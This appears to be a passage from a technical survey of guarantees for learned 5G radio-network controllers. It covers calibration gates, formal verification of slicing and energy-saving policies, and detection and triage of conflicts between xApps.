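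All four rows meet the 5 percent limit, so an operator has to check how often a gate acts as well as whether it stays within α. Kourtis and Xilouris require an action rate of at least 50 percent in their test of whether a model suits a task.

The guarantee also fails if the question changes. The team kept the network data and list of cells the same but asked for the most heavily loaded neighbour instead of the best handover target. Laya gave the same answer as before in more than 99 percent of cases and was right in only 0.9 percent. Its confidence stayed high, so the gate let it act, and 80 percent of all decisions ended in a wrong action, against a limit of 5 percent. Jev and AnyJev acted wrongly in at most about 14 percent of decisions for any changed question. Raising the threshold would not help Laya, because a model whose answer doesn't depend on the question has the same confidence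 whether that answer is right or wrong. The network has to check that it calibrated the gate for the type of question being asked.

These results come from an emulated 5G network without real radio, and simulator rules supplied the correct answers. At a limit of 1 in 100,000, each type of decision would need at least 99,999 labelled examples. In a live network, an operator would have to establish the correct answer for each one, but it can observe only the outcome of the action the network took.

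## Proving properties of a controller before it runs

Calibrating a controller to a strict limit takes a very large number of samples, but formal verification needs none. An engineer describes the system mathematically and states a property, and a program checks whether the property holds in every case the description allows, including cases too rare to turn up in a test. The program returns a proof, returns a counterexample (a case where the property fails), or runs out of time.

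A proof covers only what the engineer described. For a learned controller, that can be one of three things:

| Object of the proof | Example of a property | Missing from the description |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified model of the control logic | A phone without service finds a cell within 4 time units with probability 0.97 | The trained network, and often the radio signal |
| Trained neural network | Changing the inputs by 0.01 never moves the allocation by 16 blocks | Everything that happens after the allocation |
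| Neural network in a closed loop with the radio system | The URLLC queue never exceeds 1,000 bytes | Whatever the traffic and radio models leave out |

### Model checking a rule that switches cells off

Switching off idle cells saves power but can leave phones without service. *Towards Achieving Energy Efficiency and Service Availability in O-RAN via Formal Verification* (Metere, Ye and colleagues, 2024) studies this trade-off with PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. PRISM takes a description of a system with random events and calculates probabilities and long-run averages from all its possible states, without simulating individual runs.

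The modelled network has three cells and nine devices at fixed positions. Each cell is either operating or on standby and has room for five devices. Each device is on or off, and has a connection to one cell or to none. The rule is simple:

1. A device that switches on connects to a random operating cell that covers it and has room.
2. If there is no such cell, the device wakes a standby cell that covers it.
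3. If that is impossible too, the device has no service until a place becomes free.
4. A cell that serves no devices goes to standby.

In the base case, a device stays on for 100 time units on average and off for 10. The model is a continuous-time Markov chain, in which an event with rate λ happens within t time units with probability 1 − e^(−λt). A device that is on therefore switches off at a rate of 0.01 per unit. The team put queries such as these to PRISM:

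| Query | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `R{"operating"}=? [S]` | Long-run average power of the operating cells |
| `S=? [rc1_on]` | Long-run share of time in which cell 1 operates |
| `filter(min, P=? [F<=t ue4_rc>0], ue4_on & ue4_rc=0)` | Lowest probability that device 4 connects within t units, over all states in which it is on but has no connection |

The third query corresponds to a per-state chance constraint.

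An operating cell uses one unit of power and a standby cell 0.01. In the base case the three cells use 2.27 units on average, 24 percent less than if all three operated all the time. Seven of the nine devices connect within 4 time units with a probability of about 0.97 or more, even from the worst state. For devices 4 and 7, the probability is still only nearly 0.5 after 20 time units. Only cell 3 covers them, and it covers six devices but has room for five. The rule never moves a connected device to another cell, so the sixth has to wait until one of the five switches off. The chance of that within 20 time units is 1 − e^(−0.05 × 20), or 63 percent. PRISM's figure is lower, probably because disconnecting and connecting also take time and the waiting device may itself switch off.

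Changing one setting at a time shows where the threshold lies:

| Change from the base case | Power | Service for device 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Room for six devices in each cell | Lower, as cell 1 hardly ever operates | Almost certain to connect within 4 units |
| Room for four devices in each cell | Second highest of the six cases | Among the worst |
| Only cell 1 covers device 3 | Highest, as all cells operate nearly all the time | Almost certain to connect within 4 units |

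Good service requires each cell to have room for every device it covers. The power the network can save then depends on how much the cells overlap, because a cell can go to standby only if its neighbours cover its devices.

The model leaves out signal strength, movement, the amount of traffic and the learned part. Metere and colleagues assume that an AI-based xApp predicts how often devices switch on and off, and they put such rates into the model as constants. If the predictions are wrong, so are the calculated probabilities. The number of states is another obstacle. Each device can be on or off and connected to one of three cells or to none, which makes up to 8 combinations per device, about 134 million for nine devices and about 10¹⁸ for twenty. For larger networks the team suggests sampling runs of the model, but checking strict limits that way again requires many samples.

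### Plans whose steps take effect in the wrong order

Later work applies model checking to more realistic controllers. *ReLVaaS* (Tao, Vila and colleagues, 2025) uses PRISM to verify the reliability of reinforcement learning methods for slicing. *VeraRAN* (Hou and Yang, 2026) checks plans with several steps, such as moving phones to a neighbouring cell and then switching off the old one. Even if each command is valid and the final state is safe, the phones lose service if the old cell switches off before they have moved. This can happen because the commands travel over different interfaces with different delays.

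VeraRAN models up to six events for each command: request, delivery, acceptance, application, completion and observation of the result. The engineer declares a range for each delay, and the checker explores every order of events that these ranges allow. If any order breaks a safety rule, a repair program adds a condition, such as withholding the old cell's switch-off command until the phones have moved. The checker then examines the whole plan again.

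Hou and Yang had a language model write plans for energy saving, mobility and slicing. Of the 177 plans whose individual commands passed ordinary checks, 51 (28.8 percent) were unsafe under some possible timing, and 50 of those 51 came from tasks with urgent deadlines. In a separate set of 144 unsafe plans of kinds the repair program can handle, all passed after repair, and 87 percent of the pairs of commands could still run in either order. When all commands ran one after another instead, only 72 of the 144 plans passed within the same time limit.

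In a simulated network, the team moved capacity from one slice to another. Waiting only until the base station had accepted the first command protected none of 30 runs, because the base station had not yet made the change. Waiting until the change had taken effect protected all 30.

The proof depends on the declared delay ranges. If a base station is slower than declared, the next command stays blocked, so the plan stalls instead of becoming unsafe. For plans of 40 commands, 95 percent of checks finished within 327 ms, which is fast enough for some xApps. The proof covers the order of commands but not radio quality, so the phones could still get poor service from their new cell.

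### Bounding the output of a neural network

Verifying the trained network itself means proving something about its output for every input in a given range. Most such controllers use the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A toy policy with two ReLUs shows where the difficulty comes from. It reads a queue level q between 0.8 and 1 and outputs an allocation

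a = ReLU(2q) − ReLU(q)

Since q is positive, a = 2q − q = q, so the allocation always lies between 0.8 and 1. Suppose an engineer wants a program to prove that a is at least 0.7. The fastest method, interval bound propagation, calculates the lowest and highest value of each part and combines them. Here ReLU(2q) lies between 1.6 and 2 and ReLU(q) between 0.8 and 1, so the method gives a lower bound of 1.6 − 1 = 0.6 for a and an upper bound of 2 − 0.8 = 1.2. These bounds are correct, but the lower one is too low to prove the property. This happens because the method subtracts the highest value of ReLU(q) from the lowest value of ReLU(2q), although the two never occur at the same q.

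Splitting the range at 0.9 and bounding each half separately solves the problem:

| Range of q | ReLU(2q) | ReLU(q) | Bounds on a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1 | 1.6 to 2 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.6 to 1.2 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 1.6 to 1.8 | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.7 to 1.0 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 1.8 to 2 | 0.9 to 1 | 0.8 to 1.1 |

Both halves have a lower bound of at least 0.7, so the property holds for the whole range. A stricter property needs more pieces. Proving that a is at least 0.79 takes 20 pieces of equal width, or five if the program makes them narrow only near q = 0.8, where the bound is tightest. Splitting a single input takes little computation, but halving the range of each of 19 inputs produces 524,288 pieces.

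### Three kinds of solver

Practical tools use more precise methods, such as satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which search for a counterexample. For the toy policy, that is a q between 0.8 and 1 with a < 0.7. The solver splits each ReLU into two cases, input positive or negative, so that only linear inequalities remain in each combination of cases. Here both inputs have to be positive, so a counterexample would need both q < 0.7 and q ≥ 0.8. No such q exists, so the property holds. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, but a good solver rules out most of them without checking each one.

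Mixed-integer programming hands the same problem to an optimiser, which looks for the lowest possible output. For a ReLU with input x between l (negative) and u (positive) and output y, the engineer adds a variable z that can only be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·z, y ≤ x − l·(1 − z)

The constraints force y = x when z is 1 and y = 0 when z is 0. ReLUs whose input can't change sign, like both in the toy policy, don't need a z, so a quick round of bound propagation beforehand makes the problem smaller.

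The third approach, branch and bound, combines bound propagation with automatic splitting. Modern versions bound each ReLU with linear functions of the inputs instead of fixed numbers. For the toy policy, this preserves the dependence of both terms on the same q, which gives a = q and proves a ≥ 0.8 without any splitting. Plain intervals cannot prove that bound with any number of pieces.

### Sudden jumps in a slicing policy

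*Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026) applied all three kinds of solver to CMARS, a slicing policy trained with deep reinforcement learning. CMARS reads 19 numbers, including recent SLA violations, signal quality and the demand from other slices, and chooses how many resource units a slice gets from 15 or 30 options. The version with 30 options and two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs has about 2,700 parameters.

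Nobody knows the correct allocation for every situation, so the team compares two copies of the network whose inputs differ slightly. It checks three properties:

- Higher demand from other slices does not make this slice's allocation much larger.
- A worse signal does not make the allocation much smaller.
- A small change in any or all of the inputs does not change the allocation much in either direction.

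A small change is at most 0.01 on inputs scaled from 0 to 1, and a large change is at least 16 units out of 30, or 8 out of 15. These properties resemble the property that makes OLLA easy to analyse, which is that a lower offset never leads to a more aggressive setting.

The policy picks the option with the highest score. Solvers can't easily express this choice when the winning option is unknown, so the team asks a separate question for each pair of options, such as whether any input makes the first copy choose 3 units and the second 29. With 30 options, the first two properties take 105 questions each and the third takes 210. With a limit of 600 seconds per question, 210 questions could take one solver up to 35 hours.

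The solvers found a state in which changing the inputs by 0.001 moves the allocation from 3 units to 29. The cell was lightly loaded in that state, so the jump would mostly waste capacity. In the version with 15 options, a small change cut another allocation from 9 units to 1 while the queues were about half full and the slice had recently missed its targets. That jump is more dangerous because the slice loses most of its capacity when it needs that capacity. Measurement noise or an attacker who slightly falsifies measurements could trigger either jump.

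For the policies with two hidden layers, the mixed-integer solver solved every query within the time limit. With three layers it timed out on some queries, and other solvers solved some of those. The extra layer also made the 15-option policy violate the properties more often.

Verifying a property over most of each input's range can still cover only a small share of the possible input combinations. Zangooei and colleagues also tested Aurora, a policy with nine inputs that sets the sending rate of an internet connection. All three of its properties held over 70 percent of each input's range but failed over the full range. With nine inputs, the 70 percent ranges cover only 0.7⁹, or about 4 percent, of all input combinations. The team also had to use a version of Aurora retrained with ReLUs, because many solvers can't handle the original's smooth activation function.

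Larger networks are also harder to verify. In the same study, the solver failed to answer many more questions about a video-streaming policy with about 103,000 parameters than about one with 27,000, although the two earned nearly the same reward in training. Ericsson's link-adaptation network is over three times as large as the bigger video policy. An engineer who plans to verify a policy should therefore start with the smallest network that performs well. A proof also applies only to the weights that the solver examined, so engineers have to repeat it each time they retrain a network or compress it to run in a base station. Some properties of the video policy held at one stage of training but failed at a later one.

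A policy can also satisfy these properties and be useless. For example, a policy that always allocates 10 units never reacts to noise and passes all three checks.

### From a proved output to a proved delay

Customers care about delay, but a proof about a neural network's output doesn't bound it. Suppose a solver proves that a slicing policy always gives URLLC at least 20 resource blocks when its queue exceeds 2,000 bytes. If each block carries 300 bits per one-millisecond slot, 20 blocks empty a 3,000-byte (24,000-bit) queue in 4 ms, provided no more data arrives. If a van blocks the signal and each block carries only 60 bits, the same allocation takes 20 ms, and the queue grows if more than 1,200 bits arrive per millisecond.

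A proof about delay therefore needs a model of arrivals and radio quality, connected to the policy in a loop. The toy policy shows what this does to the bounds. Let 0.45 units of data arrive at each step, and let the allocation remove half its value from the queue:

next q = q − 0.5a + 0.45

Because a = q, the next level is 0.5q + 0.45, and the queue settles towards 0.9. Interval bounds behave very differently:

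| Step | True range of q | Interval bounds on q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.65 to 1.15 |
| 2 | 0.875 to 0.925 | 0.28 to 1.53 |
| 3 | 0.89 to 0.91 | −0.66 to 2.46 |

The true range halves at every step, while the interval becomes 2.5 times as wide. After three steps the interval includes negative queue lengths. An exact solver avoids this widening by following every combination of ReLU cases through all the steps, but the number of combinations grows exponentially. If ten ReLUs can be either active or inactive at each decision, there are about 1,000 combinations after one decision, a million after two and 10¹⁵ after five. The slicing xApp makes five decisions in 1.25 seconds.

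An engineer can sometimes avoid following the system step by step by proving an invariant, a range that the system never leaves once it is inside. For the toy loop, it is enough to show that any q between 0.8 and 1 leads to another q in that range. Interval bounds prove this once the range is split into four equal pieces, and the result holds for any number of steps. In a real cell, arrivals and radio quality vary, so the invariant has to hold for every combination of them. Because of deep fades, an engineer has to assume a minimum radio rate or accept a guarantee that holds only with some probability.

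### A decision tree as a cheap check on behaviour

Soundrarajan and colleagues give up proof for a check that can run beside an xApp. Their verifier is a set of decision trees, each a sequence of simple tests such as whether the buffer exceeds a certain size. It uses one user's bitrate, packet count and buffer size to predict which slice the user belongs to. The operator already knows the slice, but the prediction is useful because an agent trained on three slices treats each one differently, which leaves a pattern in the measurements. If a video user's measurements start to look like those of a meter, conditions may have drifted or the agent may be making unsuitable allocations.

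The team trained the trees on data from the two slicing agents in the running example, using less than 0.1 percent as many samples as it took to train the agents. On 10,000 test samples for each agent, the trees identified the right slice in 82 percent of cases for the agent rewarded for eMBB bitrate and 91 percent for the agent rewarded for small buffers. Guessing would be right about a third of the time. The public dataset had few samples for the eMBB agent, so the team used a generative model to increase them to 10,000, which means the 82 percent figure is partly based on artificial data.

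An error rate of 18 percent is high for an alarm. At the error rate in the test, the trees would misclassify about four users every second in a cell with six users and four decisions a second. An operator would have to look for changes in the error rate over time and ignore single mistakes. The accuracy may also be weaker evidence about the agent than it seems, since video users receive far more data than sensors under almost any controller.

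Soundrarajan and colleagues state that the method tests consistency and gives no formal guarantee. It would pass an agent that has always starved the URLLC slice of resources, and it might flag one that responds sensibly to a new kind of traffic.

### Proving only the fallback

In their 2026 survey, Lu and colleagues judge that direct verification of neural xApp policies is less developed than verification of simplified models. They name high-dimensional measurements, continuous actions and large networks as the obstacles. The CMARS results show that solvers can verify a small slicing policy, but only one decision at a time. No method described here gives a proof about delay for a large policy over many decisions.

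With the Simplex architecture, engineers have to verify only the fallback controller and the switching rule, so they don't have to repeat the proof each time they retrain the policy.

A short proof can bound the delay of a simple fallback controller. Suppose a URLLC slice carries ten flows of the 3GPP type for electricity grids, each limited to a burst of 255 bytes, and together they send at most 2,550 bytes in any 3 ms. The fallback always serves these flows first, in order of arrival, and the link carries at least 1,000 bytes per millisecond for them. In the 3 ms after the queue starts to fill, at most 2,550 bytes arrive and the link can carry 3,000, so the queue empties within that time. It never holds more than 2,550 bytes, so no packet waits longer than 2.55 ms. This is within the 3 ms that 3GPP leaves for the radio network, although slot boundaries and retransmissions would use up some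 of the remaining margin.

At 300 bits per block, the fallback needs 27 blocks in each one-millisecond slot while it is clearing such a burst. If it runs inside the scheduler, other traffic can use these blocks whenever the URLLC queue is empty, so the fallback uses little capacity on average. The proof still assumes a minimum link rate of 1,000 bytes per millisecond. An engineer has to measure how often the rate falls below this, which takes as much data as any other test at that level of reliability. But the result depends on the radio link, not the learned policy, so it stays valid when the policy changes.

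Controllers for whole slices can also be small enough to verify. The controller in *FORSLICE* (Banerjee, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) divides resource blocks among slices with fixed rules and no learning. At any time, a slice requests more blocks, releases unused ones or does nothing. Two slices that share a partition (a reserved part of the cell's blocks) can therefore combine these actions in nine ways, and the rules cover all nine. If one slice requests ten blocks while the other releases 15, the first slice gets ten of them and the remaining five leave the partition. If a second partition needs eight blocks at that moment, it takes those five and three more from a common reserve.

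An SMT solver then looks for an allocation that follows the rules, gives every service the blocks and throughput it should have, and leaves few blocks unused. The guarantee does not apply when the reserve is overused, so it can lapse in an overloaded cell. It also does not cover delay, so a URLLC slice would still need a rule like the one above.

Checking the neural network is still useful when the fallback has been proved. If the fallback is fast enough, a jump like the one from 9 units to 1 would trigger a switch to it instead of breaking the agreement. But if measurement noise often causes such jumps, the fallback will run much of the time, and the operator will lose the capacity that the learned policy was supposed to save. Engineers can remove some of these jumps before the policy controls a live cell by adding a solver's counterexamples to the training data.

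## Several controllers acting at once

A guarantee for one controller assumes that its environment behaves as the engineer described, sampled or simulated it. When a RIC hosts several xApps, each xApp's environment includes the others.

Suppose a cell's weakest user receives a signal of −97 dBm (decibels relative to one milliwatt) and the operator wants at least −95 dBm. A coverage xApp raises the transmit power by 1 dB every half second until the signal is strong enough, which takes one second if it runs alone. An energy-saving xApp has to keep the power under a limit and lowers it by 1 dB every half second while traffic is light. It also meets its target if it runs alone. When both run, their requests cancel out and the user stays at −97 dBm. If the power is already under the limit, the energy-saving xApp still meets its target, but the coverage xApp never does.

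Both proofs could be correct, but the one for the coverage xApp assumes that nothing else lowers the power, and the second xApp makes that assumption false. Calibration has the same weakness if the data come from a network without the second xApp. Guarantees that held whatever else was running would be easy to combine. If each of the two failed with a probability of at most 1 percent, the chance that either failed would be at most 2 percent.

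A controller's guarantee can also still hold but no longer protect the network once other controllers are running. *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN* (Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues, 2026) runs a slicing xApp on a 5G testbed with five phones. Its three slices start with 34, 33 and 33 percent of the resource blocks, and the xApp gives a slice extra blocks only after taking them from another, so the shares never add up to more than 100 percent. The experiment then adds three copies of a second xApp, each set to guarantee one phone at least 40 percent of the cell's resource blocks. Together these guarantees add up to 120 percent, and each one alone exceeds its phone's slice, because the slicing xApp never gives a slice more than 39 percent.

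The base station did not enforce the slice shares strictly, and slices exceeded their maximum share 39 percent of the time in the first 150 control cycles. A limit in an xApp's code therefore holds exactly only if the base station enforces it as a hard limit.

### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

The O-RAN ALLIANCE distinguishes three types of conflict between applications. The examples below follow the opening example and *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026).

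| Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Two applications set the same parameter | Coverage and energy-saving xApps both set a cell's transmit power |
| Indirect | One application's parameter affects another's KPI through a known link | A coverage xApp tilts an antenna, and more calls drop, which a handover xApp is meant to prevent |
| Implicit | One application's parameter affects another's KPI through a link that nobody had identified | A load-balancing xApp steers phones to a neighbouring cell while an energy-saving xApp lowers that cell's power |

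Indirect and implicit conflicts differ only in whether the operator knows how the settings are linked, so *PACIFISTA* groups them together and sorts them by structure instead. In a parameter conflict, one setting constrains another, as when an rApp switches off a cell whose power an xApp is adjusting. In a KPI conflict, different settings affect the same measurement.

Studies define conflicts differently, so their counts are hard to compare. *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference* (2025) calls a conflict implicit when one application's parameter influences another's. Sinha and colleagues use the term for a slice share that changes at least four times within a set window. In 17 minutes they logged 147 direct, 49 indirect and 11 implicit conflicts, but the first two counts mostly reflect the logging rule, which records a repeated conflict at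 most once every 20 seconds. Throughout those 17 minutes, the network could not meet its service guarantees to the phones.

Operators have had to deal with conflicts between controllers since 4G, when they first ran several automatic tuning functions side by side. *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks* (Wadud, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 106 papers on the problem. It found significant gaps in research on conflicts between control layers, such as those between rApps and xApps, and on checking whether a resolution worked.

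### From a missed target to a new setting

The O-RAN ALLIANCE's reports describe procedures for detecting and resolving conflicts but leave the algorithms open. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz fill in the steps:

1. A monitor compares every KPI with its target and reports any breach.
2. A detector looks up which parameter changed most recently and which xApp changed it.
3. It consults three tables, which list the xApps that control each parameter, the parameters that affect each KPI, and the xApps responsible for each KPI.
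4. It classifies the event. If the xApp that made the change is the only one responsible for the KPI, there is no conflict. If the tables link the parameter to the KPI, the conflict is direct when some xApp both controls the parameter and is responsible for the KPI, and indirect otherwise. If the tables show no link, the detector reports an implicit conflict when the parameter belongs to no xApp, and no conflict otherwise.
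5. A resolver chooses a new setting, and the monitor checks the result.

In the opening example, the signal is below its target. Suppose the most recent change was the energy-saving xApp's reduction in power. The conflict is direct because the coverage xApp, which is responsible for the signal, also controls the power. The simplest resolution gives one xApp priority and rejects the other's request. Other methods look for a compromise, such as the setting that maximises the product of the xApps' satisfaction scores, which rules out a setting that gives one of them a score of zero.

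Step 2 can attribute a drop to the wrong change. For example, if a van blocks the signal just after an xApp adjusts the power, the detector attributes the drop to the xApp. Step 4, as written, also misses the implicit conflict in the table above. The energy-saving xApp controls the neighbouring cell's power, which has no known link to the load-balancing xApp's KPI, so the rule returns "no conflict".

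The loop also reacts late. In the team's simulation, detection starts only after throughput has been below target for 10 seconds. A URLLC flow sending one packet per millisecond could miss 10,000 deadlines in that time. If it did, and the permitted failure rate were 1 in 100,000, it would need about 11.6 days without another failure to bring its average back within the limit. A URLLC slice therefore still needs a fallback that acts within milliseconds.

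### Rules and learned classifiers

Wadud and colleagues compared the rule in step 4 with learned classifiers. One is a graph neural network, which learns from the links between xApps, parameters and KPIs. Another reads the records as a sequence. The test simulated 13 cells in central Dublin, with an energy-saving xApp and a handover xApp that both depend on transmit power:

| Classifier | Time per conflict | Accuracy |
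|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.410 ms | 100 percent |
| Graph network | 0.118 ms | 99.05 percent |
| Graph network with extra examples of rare conflicts | 0.121 ms | 100 percent |
| Sequence network | 0.125 ms | 100 percent |

The rule scores 100 percent because it produced the correct answers for the test. The learned models were trained to copy the rule, so they copy its omissions too. High accuracy also means little when conflicts are rare. In a separate test on synthetic data, 5 to 7 percent of records contained conflicts. The plain graph network was about 97 percent accurate, but always answering "no conflict" would score at least 93 percent. On a measure that weights all classes equally, the network scored only 67 to 81 percent, while the version trained with extra examples of rare cases scored above 99 percent.

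The speed gain matters little at this scale, because 0.3 ms is a small part of a control interval of at least 10 ms. Wadud and colleagues expect rules to become too slow as networks grow, but their estimate of 100 million operations for 20 xApps covers a log of a million records, which is only about 100 operations per record. They tested at most 50 xApps and acknowledge that the graph network's own computation grows almost quadratically with the number of parameters.

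Learned detection is easier to justify when it can find links that nobody has written down, which requires training on network behaviour instead of the rule's labels. *Conflict Detection in AI-RAN* (2026) reviews such methods. One learns the links from sandbox tests, so its results depend on which tests the engineers chose and how realistic the sandbox is. Another uses correlations, with thresholds that the engineers set by hand. As with the processor cores in quiet and busy periods, a correlation in a log may not reflect cause and effect. Causal methods try to distinguish correlation from causation, but live networks provide few labelled conflicts to check them against.

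### Two slicing xApps over the air

Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN*, tested conflict resolution with real radio transmission. Their base station served three phones in two eMBB slices, A and B. Every 10 seconds, two xApps each set the maximum share of resource blocks for both slices. The first favours slice A according to how many phones that slice has, and the second always splits the blocks equally.

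With one phone in each slice, both xApps choose 50 percent, so they don't conflict. When a third phone joins slice A, the first xApp's formula gives that slice

(2/3 + 1/2) / 2 ≈ 58 percent

while the second still gives it 50 percent. Without mitigation, the allocation switched back and forth between the two. With mitigation, a controller in the RIC compared all requests and rejected the second xApp's whenever both targeted the same slice.

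The team made ten runs with mitigation and ten without. The standard deviation of a phone's throughput over time averaged 2.964 Mbit/s without mitigation and 0.649 Mbit/s with it, a reduction of 78 percent. Throughput varied less in every run with mitigation than in any run without it, so the effect is clear despite the small number of runs. Average throughput rose from 14.2 to 15.1 Mbit/s with mitigation, which is within the normal variation between runs.

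The priority rule makes the network stable by ignoring one xApp, so switching that xApp off would probably have worked as well. The rule is more useful when two xApps conflict only occasionally. The test covered one direct conflict, and neither slice had a delay or loss target.

### Estimating severity before deployment

An operator can also look for conflicts before it installs an application. *PACIFISTA* does this in five steps:

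1. It runs each application alone in a test environment, under several combinations of users, traffic and radio conditions.
2. For each condition, it records how often the application chooses each setting and how often each KPI value occurs.
3. It uses graphs of which applications set which parameters, and which parameters affect which KPIs, to find possible conflicts.
4. It measures how far apart two applications' distributions are, and combines the distances for the KPIs into a severity score between 0 and 1.
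5. It goes through the applications in order of priority and installs each one only if its severity score with every application already chosen is within the operator's tolerance.

Let F₁(x) and F₂(x) be the shares of time that a quantity is at most x under the two applications. PACIFISTA uses two distances:

K-S = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

INT = √( (1/L) · ∫ |F₁(x) − F₂(x)| dx )

Here L is the width of the range of x. Suppose one xApp always gives a slice 30 blocks and another always gives it 28, on a scale from 0 to 50. The K-S distance is 1, its maximum, because the two distributions don't overlap. The INT distance is √(2/50) = 0.2. If the second xApp gives 20 blocks instead, K-S is still 1 but INT rises to about 0.45. K-S is therefore good for detecting a difference, but INT is better for measuring its size.

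A test of this on the Colosseum emulator used five xApps that drew slice allocations at random around different averages. The first and second xApps had a severity of 0.21 for the eMBB slice, and running them together cut the slice's throughput by 16.4 percent. The first and fifth had a severity of 0.59, and throughput fell by 31.8 percent. A tolerance of 0.25 would allow the first pair and exclude the second.

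The score does not show whether a difference is harmful. The second xApp gave URLLC 51 percent more blocks than the first, which shrank the URLLC buffer by 84 percent, so the same change counted as a conflict for eMBB and was a gain for URLLC. The tolerance also has no unit, so an operator cannot derive it from a service agreement. *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* (2026) points out that PACIFISTA cannot predict the resulting network performance, so the operator has no prediction to check against live measurements.

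Distributions also don't capture timing. Suppose two xApps each give URLLC 8 blocks half the time and 20 blocks the other half, but at opposite times. Their allocation distributions are identical, so the distance between them is 0, although the allocations differ at every moment. PACIFISTA leaves the effect of such timing differences to future work. Its sample sizes are too small for strict targets. A profile from about 3,000 samples differed from one with more than 60,000 by a K-S distance of just under 0.02, and an error of that size could hide a failure rate 2,000 times the URLLC limit.

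### Deciding whether to intervene

Resolving a conflict between controllers takes computing time and signalling and can disrupt a useful application, while some conflicts end on their own. Two studies from late 2026 add a triage step for choosing whether to tolerate a conflict, mitigate it or wait before deciding.

Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), in *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN*, base the choice on an estimated net benefit:

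U = η·L − ξ·u − C

L is the expected loss if nobody intervenes. It combines a PACIFISTA-style severity score with the measured drop in the KPI, the drop's duration and the number of cells affected. η is the share of that loss that a remedy removes, u is the uncertainty, ξ is the penalty for it, and C is the cost of intervening. The controller calculates U for six remedies and picks the one with the highest value. It mitigates if that value is above 0.18 and the uncertainty is at most 0.70, tolerates the conflict if the value is below −0.02, and otherwise defers. After two deferrals it has to mitigate.

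For a remedy with η = 0.88, ξ = 0.05, an uncertainty of 0.4 and a cost of 0.10, an expected loss of 0.30 gives U = 0.88 × 0.30 − 0.05 × 0.4 − 0.10 = 0.144, and the controller waits. If the expected loss rises to 0.40, U rises to 0.232 and the controller intervenes.

In 30 simulated runs with four xApps, the controller deferred 66.8 percent of conflicts, mitigated 19.8 percent and tolerated 13.4 percent. Of the mitigations, 47.6 percent happened only because the controller had reached its deferral limit. The average net benefit per intervention was 0.132, compared with 0.034 for a controller that always intervenes. Per conflict, however, always intervening did better (0.034 against 0.027), and intervening whenever U was positive did best (0.047). Triage therefore reduced the number of interventions but lost some total benefit. All these figures come from the formula that made the decisions.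 The team never applied the decisions to the simulated network, so the study provides no evidence that triage improved throughput or delay.

Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), in *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN*, did apply them, in a simulated network of 13 base stations and 117 users. The conflict is the one between coverage and energy saving. The controller predicts the weakest user's signal by adding the requested power changes to the current value, and uses conformal prediction to put a margin around it. With 95 percent coverage the margin was 3.36 dB. Suppose the coverage xApp asks for 1 dB more and the energy-saving xApp for 1 dB less, with a limit of −95 dBm:

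| Current signal | Possible range after the change | Decision | Power change sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| −90 dBm | −93.36 to −86.64 | Tolerate | Both requests |
| −95 dBm | −98.36 to −91.64 | Defer | Only the increase |
| −102 dBm | −105.36 to −98.64 | Mitigate | Only the increase |

If the case is still uncertain after two deferrals, the controller allows as much of the power cut as the margin permits, which at −92.5 dBm is 14 percent of the cut.

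The study reports 30 percent fewer unnecessary interventions than a rule that always favours the coverage xApp. In the run behind that figure, triage mitigated 280 of 400 conflicts and the fixed rule mitigated all 400. But a deferral also holds back the power cut. If deferrals count as interventions, the number falls only from 400 to 381, or by 4.75 percent. The averages over 20 runs still favour triage:

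| Policy | Throughput | Radio energy | Signal below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 68.40 Mbit/s | 4,512.7 J | 92.8 percent of decisions |
| Coverage xApp always wins | 76.80 Mbit/s | 4,425.6 J | 78.5 percent |
| Triage | 80.15 Mbit/s | 4,396.3 J | 58.2 percent |

The statistical bound on signal power applies only to conflicts that the controller tolerates. It limits to 5 percent the share of all conflicts that are tolerated and then go wrong because the prediction error exceeded the margin. The controller tolerated only 4.8 percent of conflicts, so the bound would have held even if all of those had gone wrong. None did, which is better evidence than the bound. The bound does not cover the other 95 percent of conflicts, and the signal was below the limit at most decisions. The bound also assumes that future errors resemble the calibration errors, but a signal in a dense city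 is harder to predict than the simulated one.

### Rechecking the assumptions behind a decision

Conflict triage begins after a KPI has degraded. In September 2026, Belter and Głąbowski proposed catching some conflicts earlier by storing each accepted decision with the conditions that made it acceptable. Each record contains the action, the assumptions under which it is safe, and its dependencies on resources and other controllers. The decision stays valid only while the network meets the assumptions and the dependencies have not changed beyond set limits.

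Suppose a cell has two carriers (separate blocks of spectrum) of 100 Mbit/s each, and traffic is 60 Mbit/s. An energy controller decides to switch one off. The record of this decision lists three assumptions: traffic stays below 80 Mbit/s, the remaining carrier has enough capacity, and no other controller needs the one being switched off. Before the command goes out, a capacity controller forecasts 130 Mbit/s, which invalidates the decision even though the energy controller made no mistake. An assurance layer between the controllers and the network compares the two controllers' priorities. It can lower the carrier's power instead of switching it off, delay or reject the command, or switch the carrier back on if the command has already taken effect.

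A neural network has no explicit list of assumptions, so Belter and Głąbowski combine four substitutes: the operator's rules, the network state when the decision was made, the inputs that explanation methods rate as most influential, and a record of the conditions in which similar decisions turned out well or badly. Where these leave gaps, the layer would at first accept a decision only while the relevant conditions stay unchanged. Traffic and signal quality change with every measurement, so a strict version of this rule would cancel most decisions, while a loose one could miss an important change.

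The checks must fit in the same control interval as making and applying the decision, and 50 controllers form 1,225 pairs to compare. Belter and Głąbowski suggest checking only pairs that share a dependency and running deeper analysis in the background.

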